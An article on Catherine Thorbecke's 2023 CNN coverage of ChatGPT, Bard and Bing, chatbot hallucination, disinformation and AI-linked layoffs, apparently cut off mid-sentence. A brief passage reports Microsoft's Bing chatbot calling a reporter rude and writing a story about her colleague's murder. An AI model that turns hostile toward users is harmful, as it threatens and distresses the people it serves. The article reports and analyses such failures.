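# Catherine Thorbecke's CNN reporting on ChatGPT and the 2023 generative AI boom

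## Catherine Thorbecke and the chatbot race of early 2023

Catherine Thorbecke is a journalist who covered technology for CNN Business in 2023, when the success of OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, pushed Google, Microsoft and others to release their own. Her stories that year were about Google's chatbot Bard, the false statements chatbots make, job cuts in the technology industry, and warnings that artificial intelligence could lead to human extinction. They were news reports and features, not commentary.

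Thorbecke came to CNN from ABC News. Roush (2024), in *Bloomberg Opinion hires Thorbecke to cover Asia tech*, reports that she spent more than six years at ABC and was running its digital coverage of business and technology by the end. She had also worked at *Good Morning America*, on a team that won Daytime Emmy Awards in 2016 and 2017. ABC News' *Catherine Thorbecke* lists about 2,000 bylines going back to January 2016. The early ones are general news, including stories about a road-rage video, a lost chihuahua and the odd places where Pokémon Go players could find gyms. By early 2022, before ChatGPT existed, her subjects had narrowed and included layoffs and false information. The latest entries in ABC News' *Catherine Thorbecke News Stories and Articles* cover Peloton's plan to cut 2,800 jobs, the global chip shortage and the row over COVID-19 misinformation on Joe Rogan's Spotify podcast,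 among other subjects.

Bloomberg Opinion hired Thorbecke as a Tokyo-based columnist in June 2024. Asharq Al-Awsat's *Catherine Thorbecke* page, which collects her columns, lists her subject as Asian technology.

### ChatGPT, Bard and the new Bing

OpenAI opened ChatGPT to the public on 30 November 2022. Technology companies had already used AI for years to make recommendations, catch harmful posts and steer self-driving cars, mostly out of their customers' sight. According to Daily Maverick (2023), ChatGPT changed this by making AI itself the product. People typed in a request and got back a song lyric, a draft email or a wedding speech. *A year after ChatGPT’s release, the AI revolution is just beginning* (Thorbecke, 2023) cites an estimate that ChatGPT had 100 million active users by January 2023, making it the fastest-growing consumer application up to then.

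Generative AI is software that produces text, images or other content in response to a request. ChatGPT writes using a large language model, which developers train on vast amounts of text so that it can produce a plausible continuation of whatever a user types. The model picks a likely next word, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete. Fortune (2023) quoted Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, who placed chatbots in the same family as spell checkers and phone autocomplete.

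That procedure does not test whether the answer is true. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a professor at Brown University, told Thorbecke for *AI tools make things up a lot, and that’s a huge problem* that developers train these models to give plausible-sounding answers, so a false answer that sounds plausible counts as a success. When a language model presents a false statement as fact, researchers call the statement a hallucination.

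ChatGPT threatened Google's main business because people were asking it questions they would otherwise have typed into Google's search engine. Paul Buchheit, one of the creators of Gmail, had tweeted in 2022 that Google might be "only a year or two away from total disruption". Google's management declared a "code red" less than a month after ChatGPT appeared, according to the World Economic Forum's *Google just revealed its long-awaited ChatGPT rival* (2023). Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, moved several teams to AI products, and the company planned to unveil 20 such products within the year.

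Pichai announced Bard on Monday, 6 February 2023. Thorbecke reported the news the same day in *Google unveils its ChatGPT rival*, working mainly from Pichai's blog post. Bard was a chatbot that ran on LaMDA (Language Model for Dialogue Applications), a large language model that Google had shown about two years earlier but never made widely available. LaMDA had drawn wide attention only once, when a former Google engineer claimed that it was sentient, which AI researchers widely criticised. Google therefore already had the technology, but OpenAI had been quicker to let the public use it.

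Only "trusted testers" could try Bard at first. Pichai promised that the public would get it "in the coming weeks" and that it would draw on the web for fresh, high-quality answers. He also said AI features would soon appear in Google Search itself to summarize complicated subjects and differing points of view. His examples were everyday tasks: planning a baby shower, comparing two Oscar-nominated films, and finding something to make for lunch from what is in the fridge. Fortune (2023), also reporting on the announcement, quoted him calling AI "the most profound technology we are working on today". Near the end of her story, Thorbecke added a caution that Google had not offered. She wrote that experts had noted such tools can repeat biases and spread misinformation, so building one into a search engine could carry risks.

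Google opened Bard on 21 March, six weeks after saying it would do so in the coming weeks. Liedtke (2023), in *Google just opened up a waitlist for its ‘Bard’ chatbot*, presented the step as part of a scramble to catch up with Microsoft. Users in the United States and the United Kingdom could join a waiting list. Mello (2023), in *Google Invites Public To Test Drive Its AI Chatbot Bard*, quoted two Google vice presidents who now described the product as "an early experiment", which was much more modest than Pichai's language in February.

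Microsoft had much less to lose than Google, since its search engine, Bing, held roughly 9% of the market. Bass (2023) wrote that the company aimed to win ground from Google by being first with conversational answers. Microsoft had also invested early in OpenAI and had confirmed in January that it would invest billions more. On 7 February, one day after Pichai's post, it presented a new Bing at its headquarters in Redmond, Washington. Duffy covered the event for CNN in *Microsoft unveils revamped Bing search engine using AI technology* and quoted the line from chief executive Satya Nadella that gave the period its name: "a race starts today". She also reported the commercial reasoning, which was that more people using Bing would mean more demand for advertising on it.

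According to Microsoft's (2023) launch announcement, a user of the new Bing asked a question in ordinary language, Bing searched the web, and a language model from OpenAI summarised the results with links to the sources. The user could then ask follow-up questions in a chat window. Microsoft said that the model was more powerful than ChatGPT and customised for search, and it named its techniques for combining the model with Bing "Prometheus". In the same announcement, which was written to promote the product, Microsoft claimed that applying AI to its ranking of ordinary search results had brought the largest jump in relevance in two decades, and estimated that half of the world's 10 billion daily searches go unanswered.

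Anyone could try a few sample queries on the first day, but fuller use required a place on a waiting list. In May Microsoft dropped the list for people who signed in through its Edge browser. Its 4 May announcement of the change named OpenAI's GPT-4 among the models behind Bing (Microsoft, 2023).

Both companies moved within about ten weeks of ChatGPT's release, and the Chinese company Baidu announced its Ernie Bot in the same week of February. Fortune (2023) credited ChatGPT's popularity with starting the race and noted that even some of the makers seemed surprised. Jeff Clune, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia and a former research manager at OpenAI, told Thorbecke much the same at the end of the year, saying that the world noticed AI once ordinary people could use it themselves, at scale. His explanation fits well with the history of LaMDA, which Google had kept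 in-house for two quiet years.

### Who covered what at CNN

Several CNN reporters covered the subject, and their stories are easy to confuse, partly because of how they are republished. CNN sends its articles to local stations, which run them under the original byline, but the copies sometimes carry a different date from CNN's version and occasionally omit the byline. One station's copy of CNN's *AI is already linked to layoffs in the industry that created it* (2023) names no writer, while another station's copy of the same text credits Thorbecke.

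Two of Thorbecke's colleagues covered Bing. Clare Duffy reported on the launch, then described testing the product herself in *I tried Microsoft’s new AI-powered Bing. Here’s what it’s like*. Samantha Murphy Kelly spent longer with it. In *The dark side of Bing’s new AI chatbot*, she reported that after she had pushed it with questions for hours, it called her "rude and disrespectful" and wrote a short story about the murder of one of her colleagues. Kelly (2023) also covered the wider opening in May, in *Microsoft opens up its AI-powered Bing to all users*. Yusuf Mehdi, the Microsoft vice president in charge of its AI initiatives, told her that Bing now had more than 100 million daily users, and he dismissed calls for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems.

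Brian Fung reported the other big story of the spring in *AI industry and researchers sign statement warning of ‘extinction’ risk* (2023). The article covered the one-sentence warning that the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, published on 30 May.

Thorbecke wrote about Bing as the rival in her stories on Google's Bard. On 6 February she mentioned a rumour that Microsoft would build ChatGPT's technology into Bing, and noted that Microsoft had announced its Tuesday event shortly after Google's news came out. Two days later she described Google's presentation in Paris as an attempt to answer the new Bing. Her stories therefore follow Google's side of the race. Duffy and Kelly covered Microsoft's chatbot for CNN, including its uglier replies.

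Her main AI stories of 2023 were these:

- **6 February:** *Google unveils its ChatGPT rival*, on the announcement of Bard.
- **8 February:** *Google shares lose $100 billion after company’s AI chatbot makes an error*, on a wrong answer about the James Webb Space Telescope in Google's demonstration of Bard.
- **16 June:** *Forget about the AI apocalypse. The real dangers are already here*, on experts who feared that the extinction statement would draw attention away from present harms, meaning damage from AI systems already in use.
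- **4 July:** *AI is already linked to layoffs in the industry that created it*, on job cuts for which employers named AI as a reason.
- **August:** *AI tools make things up a lot, and that’s a huge problem*, on hallucination.
- **30 November:** *A year after ChatGPT’s release, the AI revolution is just beginning*, on ChatGPT's first anniversary.

The June date comes from the article's CNN web address, which the blog intuitivefred888 (2023) reproduced, and the July date comes from CNN's time stamp on the wire copy.

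### Reading a reporter's outlook

None of the six is an opinion piece, so readers have to infer what Thorbecke thought about AI in 2023 from her choice of topics and sources and from her wording outside the quotations.

The stories lean toward AI's problems: four of the six are about an error in a demonstration, present harms, layoffs or hallucination. The choice of experts leans the same way, though less. Seven outside specialists spoke to CNN for the four stories from June to November. Six are academics, and the seventh, Roger Lee, runs a website that tracks layoffs. The AI companies mostly appear through prepared statements, regulatory filings and remarks made elsewhere. Venkatasubramanian is the only specialist who appears in two of these stories, and in the second he called some of the industry's claims about solving major world problems "nonsense". But Thorbecke gave at least as much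 space in that story to Clune, who thought that AI was improving exponentially and that its effects had barely begun.

Thorbecke and her colleague Fung quoted different people about the one-sentence extinction statement, and their articles leave quite different impressions of it as a result. Fung quoted Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, who argued that societies can deal with several risks at once. When Thorbecke returned to the statement in June, she interviewed Bender and the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who both questioned the motives of executives who had signed it. Some of the difference also comes from their tasks, since Fung was reporting an event on the day and Thorbecke was writing about the reaction to it.

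A reporter's unattributed sentences are better evidence of her own judgement than the quotations she uses, but even they can mislead. In June Thorbecke wrote that regulators "may be the real intended audience" for the industry's talk of doom. This reads like her own view, but the next sentence attributes the idea to Bender, so the line may only summarise what Bender had told her. The end of the anniversary story is stronger evidence, because Thorbecke cited no expert when she wondered how OpenAI could benefit all of humanity when it had just nearly fallen apart over the firing and return of its chief executive, Sam Altman.

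Wording is also weak evidence because newsrooms reuse it. Thorbecke wrote on 6 February that Google was making an "apparent bid to compete with the viral success of ChatGPT", and Duffy used the same phrase a day later. Their background paragraphs on what people did with ChatGPT are almost identical, and both mention bias and misinformation in nearly the same terms. If "apparent bid" were a sign of Thorbecke's private scepticism about Google, it would also be a sign of Duffy's.

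Headlines are even weaker evidence, because editors often write them. CBS News' *Google unveils its rival to popular chatbot ChatGPT* opens with the same text as her Bard story under a different title. The June headline about forgetting the apocalypse goes further than the article, in which Thorbecke reported that some experts thought the far-off scenarios might distract from nearer harms. Editors may also decide who covers what, so even the choice of subject is an unreliable guide. AI was only part of her job. Style Magazine's *Catherine Thorbecke, CNN* lists later stories on a nationwide AT&T outage, Airbnb's ban on indoor cameras and the insurance bill for the Baltimore bridge collapse.

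Her Bloomberg columns are a different kind of evidence because they give her own opinions. NDTV has republished several, including one from February 2026 in which she argued that the real contest in Chinese AI was moving towards products that people will pay for. But she wrote them after leaving CNN, and many are about China's technology industry, so they are little help in judging what she thought of Bard or ChatGPT in 2023.

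## False answers and disinformation

Two of Thorbecke's 2023 stories are mainly about chatbots giving false answers. The earlier one, from 8 February, concerns one sentence in an advertisement for Bard. In the ad, a short animation that Google posted on Twitter, a user asks which new discoveries from the James Webb Space Telescope to tell a nine-year-old about. One bullet point in Bard's answer credited the telescope with "the very first pictures of a planet outside of our own solar system". Thorbecke reported that NASA credits the first such picture to the European Southern Observatory's Very Large Telescope, which took it in 2004. The Webb telescope launched in 2021.

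Reuters first reported the mistake. Shares in Alphabet, Google's parent company, fell 7.7% that Wednesday, cutting its market value by $100 billion. A Google spokesperson told CNN that the error showed "the importance of a rigorous testing process", which the company was starting that week with its trusted testers. But Google had picked this example for its advertisement, and checking it against NASA's records would have caught the mistake.

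### What moved Alphabet's shares

Thorbecke's headline says only that the loss came after the error. According to her article, investors might care about one wrong sentence because Google was risking its search engine's reputation for reliable information. But the Reuters report, which The Irish Times published as *Alphabet shares lose €93bn in value* (2023), blamed both the wrong answer and a Google event in Paris the same morning that "failed to dazzle". Google's presenters gave no details of how or when Bard would become part of the main search engine. Microsoft had shown off its new Bing the day before.

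Microsoft's shares rose about 3% while Alphabet's fell, which suggests investors were reacting to more than the telescope error and were rethinking which company would do better in search. Gil Luria, an analyst at the investment firm DA Davidson, told Reuters that the mistake was embarrassing, but he traced it to a rushed announcement by a company that had "fallen asleep" on putting AI into its search product. Alphabet's shares had also gained 15% since the start of the year, so some shareholders had recent profits to take.

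The error came to light just before the Paris presentation, so daily share prices cannot separate the effects of the two. The error probably prompted some of the selling and gave people a simple explanation for the rest, but the published figures do not show how much of the $100 billion it accounts for.

There was a dispute over whether the sentence was false. TechCabal's *How to lose $100 billion in one day, the Bard way* pointed out that the European Space Agency had recently announced Webb's observation of LHS 475 b, a planet almost exactly the size of Earth, so Bard could have meant the first pictures of that one planet. This defence is weak because the sentence does not name LHS 475 b, and a parent who reads "the very first pictures of a planet" will take it to mean any planet outside the solar system. Webb also did not photograph LHS 475 b. Astronomers confirmed the planet from the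 slight dimming of its star as the planet passed in front of it.

### The errors in Microsoft's demonstration

Microsoft's demonstration of Bing contained more errors than Google's, and they went unnoticed for days. The errors concerned company finances, a subject where people can lose money by relying on false answers. *Google wasn't the only one to make errors in its A.I. demo* (Gordon, 2023) described what the independent AI researcher Dmitri Brereton found when he compared Bing's answers with the original documents. Yusuf Mehdi of Microsoft had asked Bing for the main points of the clothing company Gap's latest earnings report, and Bing then compared Gap with its competitor Lululemon.

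| Figure | Bing's answer | The company's own report |
|---|---|---|
| Gap's operating margin, adjusted for impairment costs | 5.9% | 3.9% |
| Gap's sales forecast | Growth in the low double digits | A decline in the mid-single digits |
| Lululemon's operating margin | 20.7% | 19.4% (adjusted) |

The sales forecast is the worst of these, because it turns an expected decline into strong growth. CNN also found that Bing sometimes cited sources that did not contain the information in its answer. Microsoft had presented those links as an advantage of the product, and a reader who saw a link without clicking it would have trusted the answer more than it deserved.

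Microsoft's shares rose the day after this demonstration, before anyone had discovered its errors. Investors could react only to publicised mistakes, which is another reason not to treat the $100 billion as the market's price for a false answer. People make this kind of mistake too. Gordon wrote that the Very Large Telescope discovered the first planet outside the solar system in 2004. The telescope took the first picture of one that year, but astronomers had been discovering such planets since the 1990s.

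### Why language models make things up

In her August explainer, Thorbecke draws on more examples and treats Bard's telescope answer as one instance of a general flaw. A veteran New York lawyer had used ChatGPT for legal research and submitted a brief citing six "bogus" cases, which the chatbot appears to have invented. The technology news site CNET had to correct an AI-written article it had published on compound interest.

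The CNET article claimed that a saver who deposits $10,000 at 3% interest, compounding annually, would earn $10,300 after a year. The saver would earn $300 and have a balance of $10,300, so the article overstated the earnings by a factor of about 34. Vice printed the correction in full. It lists five errors, including one about the monthly payments on a car loan. Connie Guglielmo, CNET's editor-in-chief, had written that a human editor reviewed every AI-generated article before publication, and the correction appeared less than an hour after her post. The editor had therefore missed errors that school arithmetic would catch, perhaps because the text around them read well.

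Thorbecke asked two academics why this happens. Venkatasubramanian disliked both "hallucinating" and "lying", because "hallucinating" suggests that something has gone wrong and "lying" suggests bad intent. He preferred to compare a language model to his son at age four, who would keep telling a story as long as someone asked what happened next. He said of the models, "There is no knowledge of truth there." He also called them fragile, meaning that a very small change in a question can produce a dramatically different answer, which makes it hard to predict where they will fail.

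Jevin West, a professor at the University of Washington, was concerned that a chatbot gives an invented answer as confidently as it names a capital city, so users who do not already know the answer cannot tell the difference. He thought the flaw might be an intrinsic characteristic of such systems "that will always be there". Google's Sundar Pichai was a little more hopeful, and had told CBS that whether anyone could solve the problem was "a matter of intense debate" but that he expected progress.

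Two years later, researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech gave a more exact explanation. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) divide a model's training into two stages and find a separate cause of false answers in each.

In the first stage, pretraining, developers fit the model to a very large body of text. The model can learn spelling this way because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays don't. If a person's birthday appears in the text once or never, the model still learns what a sentence about a birthday looks like but has little basis for choosing the date. Of the 365 possible dates, 364 make a plausible but false sentence.

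Kalai and colleagues turned this into a mathematical bound by asking how well the model could sort statements into valid and invalid ones. Their test set is half valid statements and half random errors, and the model counts as accepting a statement if it assigns it a probability above a set threshold. They proved that, roughly:

> rate of false output ≥ 2 × rate of sorting mistakes

A model that cannot tell which statements are valid misclassifies about half of them, and the lower bound on its error rate approaches 100%. For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, the paper gives a rule that is easier to apply. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong, even if every sentence in the training text is true.

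In the second stage, post-training, developers try to remove such errors, but they also want the model to do well on benchmarks, the standard tests for comparing models. Most benchmarks award one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A blind guess at a birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point, so guessing scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. Kalai and colleagues found that nine of ten widely used benchmarks gave no credit for "I don't know", while the tenth gave some. They propose that test questions state a penalty for mistakes. If a right answer earns one point and a wrong one loses nine, answering raises the expected score only when the model is more than 90% sure.

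This explanation supports Venkatasubramanian's main point, that nothing in the basic training separates true statements from plausible ones, but it counts against West's fear that the flaw is permanent. Kalai and colleagues argue that false answers are inevitable only in models straight out of pretraining. Their counterexample is a program that looks up answers to a fixed list of questions, does sums with a calculator and replies "I don't know" to everything else. This program would never hallucinate, but it would have little practical use. The difficulty is building a system that can answer a wide range of questions and still reply "I don't know" when it lacks the answer. Shao (2025), in *New sources of inaccuracy?*, agrees with West and expects hallucinations to persist as long as models work by predicting the next piece of text. The benchmark results of 2026 suggest that developers can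 at least make them much rarer.

### Altman's forecast and the record since

Thorbecke closed her August article with a prediction Sam Altman had made to an audience in Delhi in June 2023, that it would take a year and a half to two years to get hallucination "to a much, much better place". He added that there was a balance to strike between creativity and accuracy, and joked that he probably trusted ChatGPT's answers less than anybody else on Earth. His timeline ended between December 2024 and June 2025, but the prediction is hard to judge strictly because he didn't say how to measure the improvement.

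The evidence from around the deadline does not favour him. On 9 May 2025 Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots, including ChatGPT, for the title of Kalai's doctoral dissertation. Without web search, all three gave a wrong title. Two days later they asked another model, DeepSeek-V3, for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew, and got three different wrong dates. Axios' *Why AI is still making things up* (2025) listed public embarrassments from the same weeks, including a US health department report that cited nonexistent studies and a newspaper's summer reading list with invented books attributed to real authors.

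These anecdotes cannot show how often models went wrong compared with 2023. The first good series of measurements began a few months too late to test Altman's prediction. In November 2025 the testing company Artificial Analysis launched AA-Omniscience, a set of difficult factual questions. Its net score rewards right answers, penalises wrong ones and does not penalise declining to answer. Scores run from -100 to 100, and zero means as many wrong answers as right ones. Artificial Analysis (2025) reported that the best models at the launch were right only slightly more often than they were wrong. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* gave the leading score as 13, and only four of the 40 models tested scored above zero.

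Less than a year later the leading score was 54, according to Artificial Analysis' *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The true improvement is probably larger, because the company had meanwhile removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores. Altman seems to have been right that models would improve, but he expected it too soon, at least for hard questions of fact.

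The company also publishes a "hallucination rate", which Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* defines as wrong answers divided by all questions the model did not get right, including those it declined to answer. A rate of 50% therefore does not mean that half of a model's answers are false. The last column below converts each rate into the share of all questions the model answered wrongly.

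| Model (October 2026) | Right answers | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers, as a share of all questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | 4% | about 2% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | 11% | about 5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | 50% | about 17% |

The accuracy figure for Claude Opus 5.5 is calculated from its net score of 48 and its hallucination rate. It answers more questions correctly than either Google model, but when it lacks the correct answer, it gives a wrong one about half the time instead of declining to answer, as does OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. This fits Kalai and colleagues' explanation, since a model's tendency to guess is partly separate from its knowledge. Their proposed remedy has also made some headway, as AA-Omniscience, which penalises wrong answers, is now one of nine tests in Artificial Analysis's main ranking of models.

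Many similar court cases followed the New York lawyer's. Damien Charlotin, a legal scholar who tracks court decisions involving AI-invented material, recorded more than 30 in May 2025 alone, Axios reported. Voss (2026), in *Gemini 4 Carbon Hits 4.2% Hallucination Rate*, puts the US total at 1,598 by June 2026, up from roughly 200 a year earlier. That total warrants some caution, because the rate in the article's headline conflicts with the 11% that Artificial Analysis published for the same model. The count could also have risen without models getting worse, since more lawyers were using them and judges had learned to check for invented material.

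Even with lower error rates, users cannot be sure that a particular answer is right, and Venkatasubramanian's remark about fragility has held up well on this point. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in families of four close variants. The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single try. When they had to be right every time, across repeated tries and all the variants, they averaged 85.8%. Some drop would be expected even if errors fell at random, because a model that is right 97% of the time would get four tries in a row right only about 89% of the time.

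The test measures consistency on simple tasks, and 73% of the wrong answers came from visual perception, so it is weak evidence about invented court cases. It is also harder than everyday use, because it was built from questions that at least one model had already got wrong. But someone who asks a chatbot a question usually asks only once, and cannot tell whether that answer is one of the correct ones.

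Fact-checkers at the British charity Full Fact found similarly uneven answers to ordinary questions. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*, they put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the replies to 22 of the questions by hand. Many answers were accurate, but others presented outdated policies as current or applied the rules for one part of the United Kingdom to all four nations.

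### Deliberate falsehood

Nobody meant to deceive anyone in the cases so far. Disinformation is false content that someone spreads deliberately, and Shao argues that it needs different remedies from unintentional falsehoods, since fact-checking and similar measures often assume that a person had a motive for the falsehood. He also describes a middle group, in which developers' well-meant safeguards produce false output, and cites a 2024 article by Thorbecke and Duffy for it. Chatbots can also repeat other people's falsehoods. Full Fact (2026) asked several models about fake content and false claims circulating online and received misinformation in reply, in some cases after the charity had already published a correction.

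In Thorbecke's June 2023 article, Gary Marcus warned about deliberate disinformation. He told her that the biggest immediate threat from AI was the mass production of convincing misinformation, which he thought was likely to harm democracy. Propaganda used to need writers, but a language model can produce any number of fluent articles at almost no cost.

The 2024 elections were the first big test, and the damage was smaller than he had feared. Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, examined 78 cases of AI-generated election content that *WIRED* had collected from around the world. They found no intent to deceive in half of them, and judged that the deceptive ones would have been cheap to make without AI. The Alan Turing Institute in London found no evidence that AI-generated disinformation had measurably changed the US presidential election result,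 although it thought the material had inflamed debate and amplified other false stories. It also warned that there is little data on how voters respond to this content, so a small effect could have escaped notice.

Both findings point to a weakness in Marcus's argument. The hard part of propaganda has always been getting people to read and believe false stories, and a language model helps much less with that than with writing them.

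OpenAI's own reports from 2024 fit this view fairly well. In May the company described five covert influence campaigns it had disrupted, run from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. The operators had used its models to write comments and articles, translate text and invent social media profiles. OpenAI found no sign that its tools had meaningfully increased any campaign's audience. In August it banned ChatGPT accounts belonging to an Iranian operation that had generated articles and social media comments about the US presidential election, among other subjects. Most of the social media posts it traced to the operation got few or no likes, shares or comments. However, OpenAI can report only on the accounts it catches, and operators who run freely downloadable models on their own computers have no account for it to ban.

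## Layoffs and the future of work

On 4 July 2023 Thorbecke reported for CNN that a small but growing number of technology companies were citing AI as a reason for layoffs or for rethinking whom to hire. The education technology company Chegg had told regulators in June that it was cutting 4% of its workforce, about 80 people, "to better position the Company to execute against its AI strategy". The online file storage company Dropbox had announced in late April that it would cut 16% of its workforce, about 500 people. IBM's chief executive, Arvind Krishna, had told Bloomberg in May that the company expected to pause hiring for roles that AI could replace in the coming years. He later told Barron's that people had taken this out of context and that AI would create more jobs than it takes away.

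Only Krishna was talking about AI doing work that people used to do, and he was describing a hiring pause rather than layoffs. Dropbox's chief executive, Drew Houston, told staff that the company needed "a different mix of skill sets", and when CNN asked how the change was going, Dropbox pointed to a careers page listing several AI jobs. Chegg's filing was about strategy. Neither company was quoted as saying that software had taken over the work of the people it let go. Thorbecke also wrote that AI's more immediate effect seemed to be to make companies shift resources toward it, and that whole skill sets were not becoming obsolete overnight.

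Chegg later cut far more jobs, mostly because students could get free homework help from chatbots. In October 2025 it announced that it would cut 388 jobs, 45% of its staff, and blamed AI and falling traffic from Google. It had fewer than 900 employees just before that announcement, down from about 2,000 in 2023 if 80 people were 4% of its workforce then. AI led to these job losses by drawing away Chegg's customers rather than by automating its employees' tasks.

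### Counting AI-attributed layoffs

Thorbecke's main statistic came from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs and publishes a monthly count of US job cuts. The firm attributed 3,900 cuts to AI in May 2023, the first month it listed AI as a separate reason, and all of them were in technology. *The A.I. job culling has already begun* (Shin, 2023) gave the total for that month as more than 80,000, so AI accounted for about 5%. The firm did not name the companies. Dropbox announced its cuts in April and Chegg in June, so the layoffs Thorbecke described were probably not among the 3,900.

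Both reporters presented the figure as the number of people who had lost their jobs because of AI. But Challenger counts announced job cuts and sorts them by the reason the employer gives. An employer's stated reason is weak evidence of cause, because employers also want to impress investors. Fortune (2024) reported that when the delivery company UPS announced layoffs, it mentioned its growing use of AI while telling Wall Street that it had missed its forecasts and was lowering its revenue guidance. AI was "pretty much the only positive thing" its chief executive mentioned. A company delivering fewer packages has a reason to cut staff even without AI.

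In the same article, Fortune explained that Google and some other technology companies were cutting jobs to pay for AI, since computing power and specialists are expensive. Those layoffs are linked to AI, but AI did not replace the workers. Thorbecke gave similar examples. Microsoft confirmed its multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI days after announcing 10,000 layoffs, and Mark Zuckerberg announced another 10,000 job cuts and heavy spending on AI in a single letter to Meta's staff. Technology companies were also cutting jobs because demand for digital services had weakened. By early July, the website Layoffs.fyi had counted 212,294 technology layoffs in 2023, already more than in all of 2022.

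The count can also be too low. An employer that replaces people with software may prefer not to say so, and Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, told Shin he was unsure whether companies would keep citing AI. Hiring pauses like IBM's are not counted as layoffs.

The firm's later figures show how much layoffs attributed to AI have grown. *AI-driven layoffs are shrinking the job market for recent grads* (Nolan, 2025) reported the count for the first seven months of 2025. For 2026, *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) gives the totals, and *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (CFi.CN, 2026) gives the numbers attributed to AI.

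| Period | Cuts attributed to AI | All announced US cuts | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2023 | 3,900 | over 80,000 | about 5% |
| January–July 2025 | over 10,000 | over 806,000 | about 1% |
| January–November 2026 | 142,393 | 692,510 | 21% |
| November 2026 alone | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |

The November figure was more than 16 times October's. AI's capabilities did not grow that much in a month, so the jump probably reflects a few large announcements. In November, Procter & Gamble announced plans to use automation to shrink its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030, so most of the affected workers presumably still have their jobs.

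Some of the growth may also come from employers citing AI for cuts they would once have attributed to restructuring or the economy. In the first eleven months of 2026, AI-attributed cuts rose 160% from the same period in 2025, while total announced cuts fell 41%. More than half of that fall came from government, where cuts had been unusually high in 2025, but cuts elsewhere also fell by more than a fifth. If AI were only adding layoffs to the usual ones, cuts outside government should have risen unless other causes had eased.

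However, only technology companies were citing AI in 2023. Andy Challenger said in Inland News Today's *November layoffs highest in years, report says* (2026) that consumer goods makers and insurers were now citing it too, and were tying it to long-term plans for "how the work gets done". Those plans are closer to replacing workers than anything in Houston's memo.

A simple test of such claims is whether the layoff plan names the work that AI changes. Challenger's firm and the labour-data company Lightcast hold that it should, according to Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026). The passages Thorbecke quoted from Chegg and Dropbox do not name that work. A Senate bill reported by CNN (2025) would require large companies and government agencies to report AI-related layoffs, hiring and displacement every three months, and the Labor Department would publish the totals.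 These reports would include some changes that Challenger misses, but employers would still decide what counts as related to AI.

### Dan Wang and the AI pay premium

Dan Wang of Columbia Business School, the academic in the July story, expected AI to make companies restructure but did not yet see machines replacing people. He thought the competition to worry about was between specialists who can use AI tools and those who can't. That spring, he had started requiring his students to become familiar with the tools.

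Wang may be right about individual workers but too optimistic about the number of jobs. If AI lets four people do the work of five, it has improved the work of four, but the employer may no longer need the fifth. The Stanford economists Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) point out in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* that higher productivity can raise or lower employment in an occupation, depending partly on demand. When the work gets cheaper, customers may buy enough more of it that employers still need all five people.

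Thorbecke also cited pay figures from Roger Lee, who runs Layoffs.fyi and Comprehensive.io, a website that tracks pay at some 3,000 technology companies. Senior software engineers who specialised in AI or machine learning earned 12% more on average than those who did not. Their average pay had risen about 4% since January, while the average for all senior software engineers had stayed flat. Lee called the difference "the AI premium". These are averages, and AI specialists may work for richer companies or have rarer qualifications to begin with, so an engineer who retrained in AI could not count on a 12% raise.

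The story's other pay comparison makes the premium look much larger than it was. Lee noted that Dropbox was offering a principal machine learning engineer a base salary of $276,300 to $373,800, and Thorbecke compared this with the average senior software engineer's $171,895. The Dropbox salary is 61% to 117% higher. But a principal engineer ranks above a senior one, and Dropbox is a single company that Lee had picked out for its high pay. A 12% premium would raise $171,895 to only about $192,500, so rank and employer probably account for most of the gap.

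### The anniversary article

Thorbecke returned to the subject of jobs on 30 November 2023, the day after OpenAI confirmed Sam Altman's return as chief executive. Her article on ChatGPT's first year included the views of two computer scientists. One of them, Clune, told her that many people judge AI by what it can do now and ignore how fast it is improving. He expected it to become able to do "many, many, many jobs" that people do today. He said this could give everyone more time for their families and the things they love, or it could leave a few very rich people with all the money and everyone else without pay or purpose. He wanted the public to press politicians and the industry for solutions, and suggested taxing AI companies and redistributing the money, or running more experiments with a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work.

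Venkatasubramanian was more cautious. He said people were still working out what tools like ChatGPT were good for and where they failed, and that it was "too soon to know" whether the technology had lived up to the hype. He did not expect it to disappear, and he thought the hard work would continue after the excitement moved elsewhere.

Clune was right about the rate of improvement. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite one set of software engineering tests on which AI's score rose from 4.4% in 2023 to 71.7% in 2024. But his forecast about society also depends on employers, who have to find out that a system can do a job, trust it with the job and reorganise the work around it. Venkatasubramanian's doubts were mostly about this process, and how long it takes does not depend only on how fast the models improve.

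### The two studies Thorbecke cited

Thorbecke's anniversary article mentions two studies without naming them, one finding that ChatGPT was already hurting freelancers and the other that it made consultants better at their jobs. Her description of the first matches *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment* (Hui, Reshef and Zhou, 2023). The researchers studied about 92,500 people on Upwork, a website for hiring freelancers for short projects, from January 2022 to April 2023. Hui explained in WashU Olin's *Study* (2023) that there is "little friction in this marketplace", so the effects of a new technology should appear there sooner than among permanent employees.

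Their method, called difference-in-differences, compares writers, proofreaders and copy editors with freelancers in occupations that ChatGPT affected less:

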